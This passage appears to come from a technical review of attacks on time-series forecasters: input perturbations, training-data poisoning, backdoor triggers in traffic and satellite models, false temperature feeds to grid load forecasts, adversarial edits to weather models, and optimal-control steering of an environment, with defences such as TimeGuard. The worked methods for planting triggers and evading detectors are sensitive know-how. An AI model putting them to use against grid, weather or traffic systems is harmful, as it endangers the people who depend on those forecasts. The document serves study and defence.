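The published figures suggest that something like this happened. On the Pecan Street data, from 25 homes in the Austin area, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error on INTARG's steps from 0.230 to 0.257 and the baseline's error from 0.098 to 0.161. If INTARG had found the steps where the forecaster was most sensitive to edits, its error would probably have risen faster than the baseline's, but it rose more slowly in five of the six comparisons. Extending the two FGSM trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.217 for INTARG's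 steps and 0.067 for the baseline. This estimate is rough because the response to small edits may not be linear, but it implies that most of the error on INTARG's steps was there before the attack.

The evidence that INTARG is harder to detect is also weaker than it looks. In one test on household data, a detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.165 against INTARG and 0.369 against the baseline. But Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues explain that the detector still caught a large fraction of the attacks, and that its score was low because it also flagged many clean inputs. An attacker would therefore still be caught fairly often, and would benefit only if the false alarms led the operator to stop checking.

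INTARG describes the timing of its edit more clearly than the edit. It doesn't specify whether the edit changes the whole window or only the newest reading, or how the attacker gets the true next value that FGSM normally needs. If the edit changes the whole window and the next window arrives clean, readings that the forecaster has already used change and then change back, which someone tampering with a meter couldn't do.

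### The same timing as an environment attack

An input attack that obeys all three limits has much the same timing constraints as an environment attack. A factory owner who runs machines at night to raise a demand forecast also has to act step by step, can't undo last night's consumption, and doesn't know future demand. Chen and Zhu treat this as a sequential control problem. One of Gong and colleagues' examples is in fact an environment attack. The attacker can't change the past prices that a trading system reads, so they manipulate the market to influence future prices.

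Unlike an environment attack, an input attack does not directly change the process being forecast. If the shop sells 20 items on Wednesday and an attacker records 21, the false figure affects three forecasts and then drops out of the window. It does not directly affect what customers buy on Thursday, though it may lead the shop to order the wrong amount of stock. If the attacker buys an extra item instead, the 21 is true, and the purchase may also change Thursday's sales, for example by emptying a shelf. Checking Wednesday's receipts would expose the false entry, but if the attacker had bought the item, the receipts would match the record.

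## Altering the data a forecaster learns from

A false sales figure leaves the shop's input window after three forecasts, but it may stay for years in the record the shop uses to fit its model. It can skew the fitted coefficients and so distort forecasts made from true data long after the attacker has lost access.

Suppose Bob wants to buy Alice's company and forecasts each quarter's profit as a fixed multiple of the previous quarter's. If profit was $10 million in each of the past five quarters, the least-squares estimate of that multiple is 1, and he forecasts $10 million for every future quarter. If Alice raises the latest figure to $12 million after he has fitted the model, his forecast rises to $12 million, but it returns to $10 million as soon as a true figure of $10 million arrives. If she instead changes the five figures to $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 million before he fits the model,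 the total is still $50 million, but the estimated multiple becomes 1.104. When a true figure of $10 million arrives later, Bob forecasts $11.0 million for the next quarter and $14.8 million for four quarters ahead.

### One value in several training examples

Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, worked out how Alice can choose such changes for an autoregressive model. Before fitting, Bob cuts the series into examples, each with a few past values as inputs and the next value as the target. With two lags, a series of six values a to f gives four examples:

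| Inputs | Target |
|---|---|
| b, a | **c** |
| **c**, b | d |
| d, **c** | e |
| e, d | f |

When a forecaster predicts each value from the previous two, changing one value in the training series alters the target of one example and an input of two others. With p lags, a value away from the ends of the series appears in p + 1 examples. For a neural forecaster that reads 96 steps and predicts the next 96, it appears in up to 192. Earlier attacks on regression changed only the inputs or only the targets, so they don't apply here.

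Alice wants Bob to learn the coefficients θ_target. Her problem is to

minimise ½‖θ(δ) − θ_target‖², subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ(δ) stands for the coefficients that Bob would fit to the altered series and C is her budget. This is a bi-level problem, because each trial value of δ requires solving Bob's fitting problem again. The chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

(θ − θ_target)ᵀ · ∂θ/∂D · ∂D/∂δ

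Here D is the table of examples. The middle factor is the effect of each entry on Bob's coefficients, and the last factor records where each value of the series appears in the table. Alice takes a small step against the gradient, scales her changes back if they exceed the budget, refits Bob's model and repeats. She could calculate the best edit exactly when she edited only the input window, but her changes now affect both inputs and targets, so the search may stop at an edit that isn't the best.

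Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 synthetic series of 100 values, using seven lags. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 2 lowered the average loss from 0.393 to 0.294 for the nearest targets, which were 1.294 from Bob's honest coefficients, and from 0.722 to 0.580 for the farthest, which were 1.514 away.

The paper reports that the smallest budget moved Bob's model by 0.911 on average, but this number comes from subtracting a loss, which is half a squared distance, from a distance. By the paper's formula, the loss without an attack should be 0.837 for the nearest targets. That would mean a budget of 0.25 removed more than half of the loss, and a budget eight times as large removed only a little more. Extending the trend in the results back to a budget of zero gives a loss of about 0.42 instead, so the smallest attack may have achieved much less than the paper suggests.

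### Moving real sales between quarters

Alice may be able to alter the data without falsifying anything. She can bring sales forward by shipping distributors more than they can soon sell, which is known as channel stuffing, or she can move a large purchase to a quarter that already looks poor, so that later quarters seem to show a recovery. Alfeld and colleagues note that she may be able to do this legally. Because the accounts record real transactions, this is an environment attack that changes the training data.

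Alice has more freedom in the mathematics than a real firm has. Her budget allows her to add profit to every quarter, whereas moving a sale to one quarter removes it from another. It is easy to include that limit by requiring the changes to sum to zero. Timing is harder to deal with. Like any environment attacker, Alice can't change the past, so she would have to start several quarters before the sale of her company. Distributors with full warehouses will also order less the next quarter.

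### BackTime

Alice's changes affect Bob's forecasts whatever data he sees next, but a backdoor leaves forecasts normal until the attacker supplies a trigger. *BackTime* (2024) introduced backdoors to multivariate forecasting. Its attacker can edit the training data and later write the trigger into the input window.

The attacker first trains a surrogate, a forecaster that stands in for the victim's, and picks the times when the surrogate's errors are largest. At each of these times, the attacker overwrites two consecutive stretches of some of the variables, the first with a trigger and the second with a target pattern. For example, after a road sensor counts 100 cars, the attacker might change the next four counts to 103, 98, 104 and 99, and the seven after that to 100, 110, 120, 130, 120, 110 and 100. A forecaster trained on this record learns to predict a peak after the small fluctuation.

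A small graph network generates each trigger by combining the values just before it across sensors whose series are related, so the trigger changes with recent conditions. The network uses no later data, so an attacker could also run it live. Training the generator is another bi-level problem, because the generator should bring the surrogate's forecasts close to the target pattern, but the surrogate depends on the poisoned data. The attacker therefore alternates between training the surrogate and improving the generator.

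Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *TimeGuard*, using 12-step forecasts on Californian traffic data. Averaged over three forecasters, the triggered forecasts were 14.2 from the attacker's target, closer than the normal forecasts were to the true traffic (17.6). With a fixed random trigger, the forecasts were 17.8 from the target. Much of the effect therefore comes from planting any consistent trigger, even without the generator.

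The usual description of the poisoning rate, 3% of time steps and 30% of variables, understates how much data the attacker changes, because the 3% counts only the time steps where each edit begins. Each edit covers eleven steps, four for the trigger and seven for the target pattern, so the attacker overwrites up to a third of the time steps in those variables, or about a tenth of all the values in the record.

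### Delayed patterns and longer forecasts

BackTime's pattern has to start immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every variable. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDBA, which gives the generator a starting position for each variable. A trigger at six o'clock could then produce false congestion at half past six on one road and at seven on another. On weather data, the attacked model's forecasts were about 3.5 from the target with TDBA, compared with 23.2 with BackTime. But the test moved the pattern to a random position for each variable, and each BackTime model had learned only one of the six possible positions. On one traffic dataset, copying real stretches of data that came before similar patterns worked almost as well as TDBA, with a distance of 18.6 against 17.2.

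Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could create the trigger physically by controlling traffic at intersections, so that the backdoor would respond to accurate measurements of manipulated traffic. In their experiments, however, they write the trigger into the data. To reproduce it on the road, an attacker would have to hold traffic close to computed values at nearly a third of the sensors for four consecutive readings.

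BackTime has little effect on longer forecasts. Xiang and colleagues compared it with BadTime, their own backdoor, which requires the attacker to run the victim's training. Across six forecasters and seven datasets, the 96-step forecasts' average distance from the attacker's target was 0.725 for models with no backdoor, 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime. At 720 steps, tested on one dataset and one forecaster, the distances were 0.960, 0.857 and 0.505.

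BadTime spreads its trigger over several variables and places each piece at the delay where that variable is most strongly related to the target. It also gives the poisoned examples their own weight in the training loss so that the clean examples don't outweigh them. Without this weighting, the distance in one test rose from 0.312 to 0.561. An attacker who can only edit the data can't change the loss, so part of BadTime's advantage comes from greater access.

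Evidence is mixed on whether a defender would notice BackTime's edits. Liu and colleagues tested an anomaly detector on traffic data, and it scored between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Xiang and colleagues got average scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 on three sets of electrical transformer data. Detection scores for BadTime's triggers stayed near 0.5 on most datasets.

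Most of this work evaluates a backdoor by the forecast it produces. *Mind the Intention* (2026) instead designs backdoors based on the disruption a false forecast would cause in a power distribution network.

### Removing a backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences from other fields, mainly image classification, and found that most failed. The table shows how some of these and their own defence, TimeGuard, performed against BackTime on the traffic data. A good defence keeps the normal error low and the distance from the attacker's target high.

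| Defence | Normal error | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral (filters out unusual examples) | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| ABL (looks for examples learned early) | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Filters that evaluate each window as a whole miss poisoned windows because most of the variables in them are clean. ABL relies on the model learning poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, but in forecasting their losses soon become similar, partly because windows overlap and many contain only part of an injection. Fine-pruning and PDB do somewhat better, but they need data the defender knows is clean.

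TimeGuard judges each variable separately. It trains a model to predict the past from the future and favours windows that this model reconstructs well, because the attacker planted a link from trigger to target but not the reverse. It also avoids windows that closely resemble many others, as poisoned ones tend to. Training starts with the windows that pass both tests and gradually expands to as much as half the data. Training this way takes 1.58 times as long as ordinary training. When the attacker designed the poison to pass both tests, the distance fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still about twice the distance without a defence.

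The defence was less successful on electrical transformer data. It raised the distance from 0.81 to 1.44, hardly more than PDB's 1.42, and increased the normal error by 14%. These scores also don't measure how far a triggered forecast is from the truth, so a defence could score well by turning a targeted attack into an untargeted one, with the forecast still wrong.

A victim of BadTime can try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model, because it still holds the clean data that it sent to the attacker for training. Xiang and colleagues retrained backdoored models on some of that data and measured how much of the backdoor's effect disappeared. Retraining on 5% of the data removed 18% to 52% of the effect, depending on the dataset, and retraining on half of it removed 86% to 94%. Retraining on that much data means redoing much of the work the victim outsourced. If the attacker poisoned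 the stored record itself, as in BackTime, the victim may have no clean copy to retrain on.

Defences against poisoning can also do harm. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies attackers who weigh the damage they cause against the risk of detection, since a victim who detects poisoning can discard the data. In some cases, the defended model did worse under attack than an undefended one.

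### When the forecaster retrains

Many operators refit their forecasters on recent data to keep up with changes in demand. Any lasting attack on the environment or a sensor then also poisons the training data, even if the attacker didn't intend this. An input attack poisons the training data only if the altered values stay in the record. They do when the attacker edits the database, but not when the attacker alters a request on its way to a rented forecaster.

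Suppose a factory runs its machines every night for three months, raising night-time demand from 100 to 110 megawatts. Each month, the operator refits a very simple model that forecasts night-time demand as the average of the past year's nights. By the end of the attack, the forecast has risen to 102.5 megawatts. It stays there for nine months after the factory stops, then takes another three to return to 100. An autoregressive model would recover faster because its input window clears within days. However, training on the jump in demand would tend to make it treat high values as persistent, so later false readings would affect its forecasts further ahead.

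A meter that reads 10 megawatts too high on certain nights would produce the same record as 10 megawatts of real extra demand on those nights, and therefore the same fitted model and forecasts. The forecasts' actual errors would differ, because refitting on the false readings trains the model to predict demand that doesn't exist. If the operator checks the forecasts against the same meter, they will seem equally accurate in both cases.

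Theoretical work on repeated poisoning covers only part of this problem. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives guarantees against an attacker who watches the model and adapts, for models that update with each new data point. It assumes that each point has the same fixed chance of being poisoned, whereas a tampered meter falsifies every reading for weeks. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of updates from those whose attacks increase in number as the model updates. The factory is in the first group if it stops after three months and in the second if it never stops. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over many updates as a topic for future research.

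Retraining can also weaken the anomaly detector that checks the data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that many operators periodically rebuild their detectors from stored logs. If those logs contain months of attacked readings, the new detector may learn to treat them as normal.

The European Space Agency has encountered this problem in models that forecast satellite telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home. Operators have to retrain these models as conditions and mission phases change, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński et al., 2025) describes a competition to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 poisoned models. The training data contained pairs of identical triggers, so each model learned to forecast a second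 copy whenever it saw the first. Contestants had a clean model and clean data for comparison, but not the poisoned data.

Kotowski and colleagues want the shape of each trigger as well as a warning, because a new sequence of commands to the satellite can leave the same kind of trace in a model as an attack. An engineer has to see the pattern to tell which it is. The grid operator must make a similar decision about the factory. Dropping the three months from the training data would remove the effect of an attack, but if the factory had added a permanent night shift, those months would be the most important ones to keep.

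## Tampering with sensors and data feeds

When a meter reads 10 megawatts too high, the operator's forecasting software, its archive and any company that buys the data all receive the same false figure. If an intruder edits only the operator's database, the meter's own log still holds the true reading, and comparing the two can expose the edit. But when an attack alters the measurement itself, all the copies agree, so the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a second meter on the same line.

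An attack on a shared source is also harder to limit to one forecaster. Someone who falsifies a public thermometer misleads everyone who uses its readings, and any of them may notice.

Much of a forecaster's data comes from other organisations' feeds, such as hourly temperatures from a weather service. An attacker who corrupts the feed at the service affects every customer, but altering only the copy sent to one customer is an input attack, even if the false numbers are the same in both cases.

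### False temperatures for a demand forecaster

People use more electricity for heating and cooling when the weather is extreme, so grid operators forecast demand from temperatures as well as past demand. An operator may guard its demand records carefully but get its temperatures from an online service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested what an attacker could do by altering only the temperatures. They knew of no earlier security study of demand forecasting.

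In one study, researchers trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017 and weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. An attacker who could change each temperature by a few degrees tried to push the demand forecast up or down.

Without the networks' parameters, the attacker used either a substitute model trained on past data or queries to the real forecaster. In the query attack, the attacker raised and lowered one temperature at a time and compared the two forecasts to decide which way to move it. With 24 hourly temperatures for each of five cities, one round takes 240 queries, two for each temperature.

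The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C).

| Forecaster | No attack | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute had the same training data as the real forecaster, and the attacker knew which type of network to copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less or different data could weaken this attack.

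An attacker limited to changing temperatures by 1°F could still move the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, which is at least 5% of Swiss demand. A real temperature change that small is unlikely to affect demand that much. The network was probably reacting to differences between cities and hours that real weather rarely produces.

Chen and colleagues then fed the false forecasts to a simulated grid with seven generators. Each day the operator used the forecast to schedule the next day's generators, keeping a reserve of 3%. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the operator had to cut off customers on 19 of 70 days with the substitute attack and on 22 with the query attack. On at least 60 days, the scheduled generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. Raising the forecasts made the operator run generators it didn't need. On some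 days this added four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000, which is about a fifth of a normal day's cost if the increase covers the whole day.

These shortages follow almost directly from the set-up. A 3% reserve is less than 300 megawatts, and the false forecasts could be more than 1,000 megawatts too low. The simulated operator also couldn't start another generator during the day or import power from a neighbouring country. Chen and colleagues expected that tighter limits on the generators would make the damage worse. A more realistic grid would have such limits, but it would also give the operator more ways to recover.

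The false numbers in this attack are temperature forecasts, so nobody can check them against a thermometer until the next day. An operator can compare forecasts from two weather services, but these often differ by about a degree, which is enough to hide the smaller edits.

### Tiny changes to a global weather map

An attacker who misleads the weather models themselves could put false temperatures into many feeds at once. These models start from a global grid of values such as temperature, wind and pressure. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that they describe as the most accurate AI weather model. They assume that the attacker has a copy of the model, which is realistic because Google has published it. A query attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 500 days against a model that issues one forecast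 every 12 hours.

GenCast reads the two latest grids, 12 hours apart, and produces the next one. It starts with random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two grids. To forecast further ahead, it repeats the process from its own output. A two-day forecast takes four rounds, or 160 steps, and computing a gradient through all of them needs too much memory and time. Earlier attacks on models of this kind approximated each round with a single step from a random noise level. Imgrund and colleagues use two steps, one from the noisy half of the process and one from the cleaner half, and draw new noise levels each time they update their edit to the input. With the single-step approximation, their attack achieved 59% of its full effect on wind speed and 34% on rainfall.

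The edit to each variable had to average zero over the globe, and its standard deviation could be at most 0.25% of the background error, which is the typical difference between a short-range forecast and the grid that the weather service later adopts. If that difference were 1°C, a typical edit could be no larger than 0.0025°C. Even if the attacker concentrated the largest allowed edit to a variable on one of the 65,160 grid points, the value there would change by only about 0.6 background errors.

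The researchers chose 100 large cities, each with a random date in 2022, and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme weather there two days ahead. With the largest change allowed to the input, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6°C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. Many of these forecasts would be absurd; for example, a city at 30°C would get a forecast of nearly 55°C. The researchers defined a believable extreme as a departure from normal that a place would see in about one year out of a hundred. Producing one took a change of only about 0.08% of the background error for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain.

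The algorithm limits the size of the changes but not their number, so it can alter every value on the globe, even though the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

The attack could also hide real events. Starting two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020, it made GenCast forecast that the storm would release its rain over the ocean and weaken before landfall. It moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. It also removed the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast, but made the forecast too cold, with temperatures of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea that a meteorologist would be unlikely to believe during a summer heat wave. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a normal temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

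Imgrund and colleagues also asked whether a weather service could detect the edits from the extra noise they add. Even assuming that the service knew the normal amount of noise exactly, they found that a standard test of variance would catch only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. They conclude that statistical detection isn't viable. However, the test measures only the total amount of noise, and the edits work because of how the noise is arranged, so the result doesn't rule out a test for unusual patterns.

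Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an older model that forecasts 20 variables in six-hour steps. They tried to make its forecast for 24 hours ahead match the conditions for 120 hours ahead, so that the false forecast would still look like real weather. With no limits on how they edited the input, the temperature forecast came closer to this target than to the truth.

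Arif and colleagues then added limits to make the edit harder to notice. The attacker could alter only near-surface temperature, and in one test only over South America. Penalties in the loss discouraged abrupt changes between neighbouring points and values outside the normal range. Altering temperature alone across the globe worked about as well as altering every variable. Altering it only over South America changed the forecast there, but the result didn't look much like the target. They suggest that the model mixes information from different places, which dilutes a local edit.

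They describe both edits as smaller than random noise that has little effect on FourCastNet. The global edit was 0.565 times the size of this noise and the South American one 0.105 times. But these ratios compare totals over the whole grid, and the noise changed all 20 variables everywhere, while the edits changed only temperature. The global edit was typically about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the temperature values it altered. The South American edit, which covered about 6% of the grid points, was about twice as large as the noise in the values it altered. If the model's inputs were scaled in the usual way, with one unit equal to the standard deviation of temperature across the globe (around 20°C), typical edits were more than 10°C. A meteorologist would notice a change of that size, even if it was smooth.

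### From a satellite to the grid

Both papers describe an attacker who corrupts weather observations, but both experiments instead alter the gridded estimate of the atmosphere that a weather service produces from those observations. The service produces this estimate through data assimilation, which combines the observations with its previous short-range forecast. Satellites supply about 90% of the observations, and land stations, balloons, ships and aircraft supply much of the rest.

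In the simplest case there is one grid point, one reading z and one earlier forecast b. The estimate is

g = b + K · (z − b), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_z²)

Here σ_b and σ_z are the typical errors of the forecast and the reading. If the forecast is 18°C, the reading is 20°C and they are equally reliable, K is 0.5 and the estimate is 19°C. Raising the reading by 1°C raises the estimate by only 0.5°C.

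A false reading can also affect later estimates, because each estimate feeds the next short-range forecast, which becomes the next b. If the temperature is steady, a single reading that is 1°C too high leaves an error of 0.5°C, then 0.25°C, then 0.125°C. A sensor that always reads 1°C too high produces errors of 0.5°C, 0.75°C and 0.875°C, approaching the full degree. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this carry-over by spreading smaller changes over a longer time.

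In a real system, K is an enormous matrix. One reading changes many nearby grid points, and a temperature reading can also change the estimated wind and pressure. An attacker who wants a particular edit δ to the grid must therefore find false readings a that satisfy K · a = δ, and for many edits there may be none. Alice faced the same difficulty when no change to Bob's window could make him forecast 1, 10 and 10. The edits in *Forecasting Fails* look especially hard to produce with false readings, because they change temperature but leave wind and pressure unchanged.

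Imgrund and colleagues discuss this gap, arguing that their limit is realistic because about 100 satellites contribute to the grid, so an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the observation error, well above the 0.25% they allow. This is a reasonable estimate of how much noise one satellite could add, but the attack depends on the pattern of the noise, and the estimate doesn't show which patterns one satellite could produce.

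Timing is another obstacle. The attack computes its edits from two complete grids, but each grid exists only after the satellite's readings have gone into it. Someone falsifying those readings would have to predict the grid, including the data that every other source was about to supply. The attack also chooses its edits to the two grids separately, whereas a false reading in the first would carry over into the second. And because the weather service issues a new forecast every 12 hours, the attacker would have to keep falsifying readings until someone acted on the false forecast.

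As tested, both are input attacks. They show that an intruder inside a weather centre could substantially change a forecast by altering the grid, and that very small alterations are enough for GenCast. It is unclear whether the operator of one satellite could do the same. That question may become easier to answer because researchers are building models that take raw observations as input and do the assimilation themselves. An attacker with a copy of such a model could compute gradients for the satellite's readings.

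### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Someone may have tampered with the weather station at Paris's main airport on two days in April 2026. On 6 April, at about 7 p.m., the temperature reading jumped to 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, according to Kennedy and colleagues. On 15 April, the reading peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, The Straits Times reports. One user of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 on the first day, and another made more than $21,000 on the second by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C.

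Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that its complaint to the police was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. Besides the hairdryer, forum users suggested a lighter, according to Michigan Public (2026). None of the April reports established the method or who was responsible.

The fall in humidity is weak evidence that someone heated the air around the sensor rather than altering the recorded data. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Going from 16.9°C to 21.9°C would reduce it by about a quarter, for example from 80% to 59%. A hairdryer would have this effect. Changing only the temperature in a computer file would leave the humidity as it was, though a careful intruder could have changed both.

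The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to iGaming Capital's *France orders ISPs to block access to Polymarket* (2026). France's gambling regulator had Polymarket blocked in July and said that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026) says the sensor affair triggered the block, but reports no result from the investigation.

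Whoever raised the reading was trying to change how bets were settled, which is easier than changing a forecast. The bets paid out on the day's highest reading, and one false reading is enough to set a maximum. If the thermometer had read 5°C too high for half an hour, the day's average would have risen by only 0.1°C. A weather model would also have combined the reading with others nearby, and routine quality checks might well have rejected it. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so the bets still depended on a single site.

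Other people relied on the same thermometer. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings, and Ruben Hallali's company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the station's readings. Hallali was among those who reported the spike to Météo-France. Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, also raised the alarm.

If the cause was hot air, the case falls between a measurement attack and an environment attack. The reading can be split into three parts:

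reading = city temperature + (air at the sensor − city temperature) + instrument error

A fault in the thermometer, or a false entry in its software, changes the recorded temperature. A hairdryer changes the temperature of the air around the sensor, which the thermometer then records correctly. Both have the same effect on a forecast of electricity demand in Paris. The misleading reading makes the forecast worse because it doesn't change how many people turn on their heating.

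For the bettors, there was almost no difference between altering the input and altering the environment. Their contracts depended on the recorded temperature, so a false record changed the outcome they had bet on. A trader whose model correctly predicted the day's actual high from earlier readings could still have lost.

Whether heating the air near a thermometer is sensor tampering or an environment attack depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Heat from a hairdryer disperses within minutes and has no effect on the next day's weather. Laying black tarmac around a weather station would warm the air there for years, but the readings would still be misleading for the city as a whole. Paving over a district's parks would change the temperature its residents feel, so a forecaster for that district would be wrong to ignore it. In a small greenhouse, a single fan heater beside the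 thermometer is enough to change the environment, because it soon warms all the air the grower cares about and the reading is then accurate for the whole greenhouse.

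## Steering forecasts by changing the environment

Some of the warmth a greenhouse heater adds in one hour remains in the next, so an attacker who uses the heater to steer a model's forecasts has to consider later forecasts when choosing each hour's heat. Chen and Zhu showed how to make these choices at the lowest total cost by treating the attack as a problem in optimal control, the theory engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft or chemical plants over time.

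In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) had already argued that control theory suits attacks on machine learning because an attacker's changes, like control inputs, tend to be subtle and to depend on one another. In most of Zhu's examples, the attacker steers the learner, for instance by feeding it a sequence of poisoned training examples. In the later paper, the attacker leaves the forecaster unchanged and steers the environment to bring the forecast to a chosen value.

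### The greenhouse as a control problem

Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the greenhouse is warmer than the air outside at hour t. Each hour the sun adds 1 degree and half of the existing warmth remains, so without interference

x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·x(t)

and the greenhouse settles at 2 degrees. As in Chen and Zhu's AR(1) example, the grower's forecaster uses 0.9 + 0.6·x(t), so at 2 degrees it forecasts 2.1.

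The attacker's heater adds u(t) degrees to the next state. To get a forecast of 2.7, the attacker has to warm the greenhouse to 3 degrees, because 0.9 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.7. The heater must then add 0.5 degrees every hour to keep it there, since the greenhouse would otherwise cool to 2.5 in the next hour.

In the general version, the next state can depend on several past states, and a random disturbance w(t), such as a passing cloud, affects it along with the attacker's push u(t). The attacker sees the current state before choosing u(t), but not w(t), whereas Alice could see her whole window. The forecaster is an autoregressive model whose coefficients stay fixed throughout the attack.

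### Which forecasts count

The attacker wants to minimise the expected value of

Σ β(t′|t) · [y(t′|t) − τ(t′|t)]² + Σ λ·u(t)²

Here y(t′|t) is the forecast made at time t about time t′, and τ(t′|t) is the attacker's target for it. The weight β(t′|t), between 0 and 1, sets how much that forecast matters, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The first sum covers forecasts made from time 1 onwards about times up to T, the last time the attacker cares about. It leaves out forecasts made at time 0 because the attacker acts too late to change the state they are based on.

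Chen and Zhu's weights can select the forecasts for "tomorrow", those for the last day, or all forecasts, and each choice leads to a quite different attack. The table shows what the greenhouse attacker would do if heat were free, the target were 2.7 and T were 4, with time measured in hours instead of days. Each cell gives the temperature and, in brackets, the heat added to reach it.

| Forecasts that count | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
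|---|---|---|---|
| For the next hour | 3.00 (+1.00) | 3.00 (+0.50) | 3.00 (+0.50) |
| For hour 4 | 4.33 (+2.33) | 3.50 (+0.33) | 3.00 (+0.25) |
| All | 3.24 (+1.24) | 3.13 (+0.51) | 3.00 (+0.43) |

An extra degree at hour 1 raises the forecast for hour 4 by only 0.216 degrees, because the forecaster multiplies the effect by 0.6 at each of three steps. To steer the hour 4 forecast, an attacker must therefore overheat the greenhouse at first and let it cool as hour 4 approaches. An attacker who wants to steer every forecast can't hit all the targets, even if heat is free, because one temperature determines all three forecasts made at hour 1. The best compromise is 3.24 degrees, which gives forecasts of 2.84, 2.61 and 2.46.

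The patterns also differ in how many forecasts they count. With T = 4, there are three next-hour forecasts but six forecasts in all, so the same λ would be a relatively weaker penalty on effort for an attacker who counts all six. In their experiments, Chen and Zhu set λ by multiplying a base value by the total weight and dividing by T, which here makes λ twice as large for that attacker as for one who counts only the three next-hour forecasts.

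### Planning two pushes

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and the attacker cares about two forecasts, made at hours 1 and 2, each for the following hour. Without an attack, both forecasts are 2.1. Each misses the target by 0.6, so the total loss is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72.

A greedy attacker considers only the next forecast. Starting from 2 degrees, a push of u leaves the greenhouse 1 − u short of 3 degrees, and the forecast misses by 0.6 times that amount. The greedy attacker therefore minimises

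0.36·(1 − u)² + 0.1·u²

and adds 0.36/0.46 = 0.783 degrees. An hour later, the same calculation gives a second push of 0.476.

An attacker who plans both pushes starts with the second. If the greenhouse would reach s degrees at hour 2 without another push, the best push is 0.783·(3 − s), and the cost of that push and the remaining miss comes to 0.0783·(3 − s)². The first push already affects s, because half of it remains an hour later, so 3 − s equals 1 − 0.5·u(0). Adding this future cost to the greedy attacker's formula gives

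0.36·(1 − u(0))² + 0.1·u(0)² + 0.0783·(1 − 0.5·u(0))²

This is lowest when u(0) is 0.832, and the second push is then 0.457.

| Attack | First push | Second push | Forecasts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.10, 2.10 | 0.7200 |
| Greedy | 0.783 | 0.476 | 2.57, 2.62 | 0.1073 |
| Planned | 0.832 | 0.457 | 2.60, 2.62 | 0.1061 |

The plan moves some of the heat to the first hour, where it helps steer both forecasts. This saves only about 1% here, because the greenhouse loses half its warmth each hour and there are only two forecasts.

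Both attacks stop short of 2.7 degrees because, under this formula, the penalty for the extra effort outweighs the gain from the last few hundredths of a degree. That suits an attacker who benefits a little from every rise in the forecast. But if the grower's vents open only when the forecast reaches 2.7, neither attack opens them and the heat is wasted. To open them, an attacker would have to aim above 2.7 or reduce the penalty on effort.

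The solution is a rule for responding to the state, not a fixed schedule. The second push is

u(1) = 1.565 − 0.391·x(1)

If a cloud passes and the greenhouse is at 2.5 degrees at hour 1 instead of the expected 2.83, the attacker adds 0.587 degrees instead of 0.457.

### The general solution

The same backward calculation works for any number of steps and lags when the environment is linear. Control engineers call the solution a linear quadratic regulator, because the dynamics are linear and the costs are squared. Chen and Zhu collect the recent states in a column X(t) = (1, x(t), …, x(t−p+1)), with a leading 1 to carry the constant term. The environment and the next-step forecast are then

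X(t+1) = A·X(t) + B·(u(t) + w(t))

Y(t+1|t) = C·X(t)

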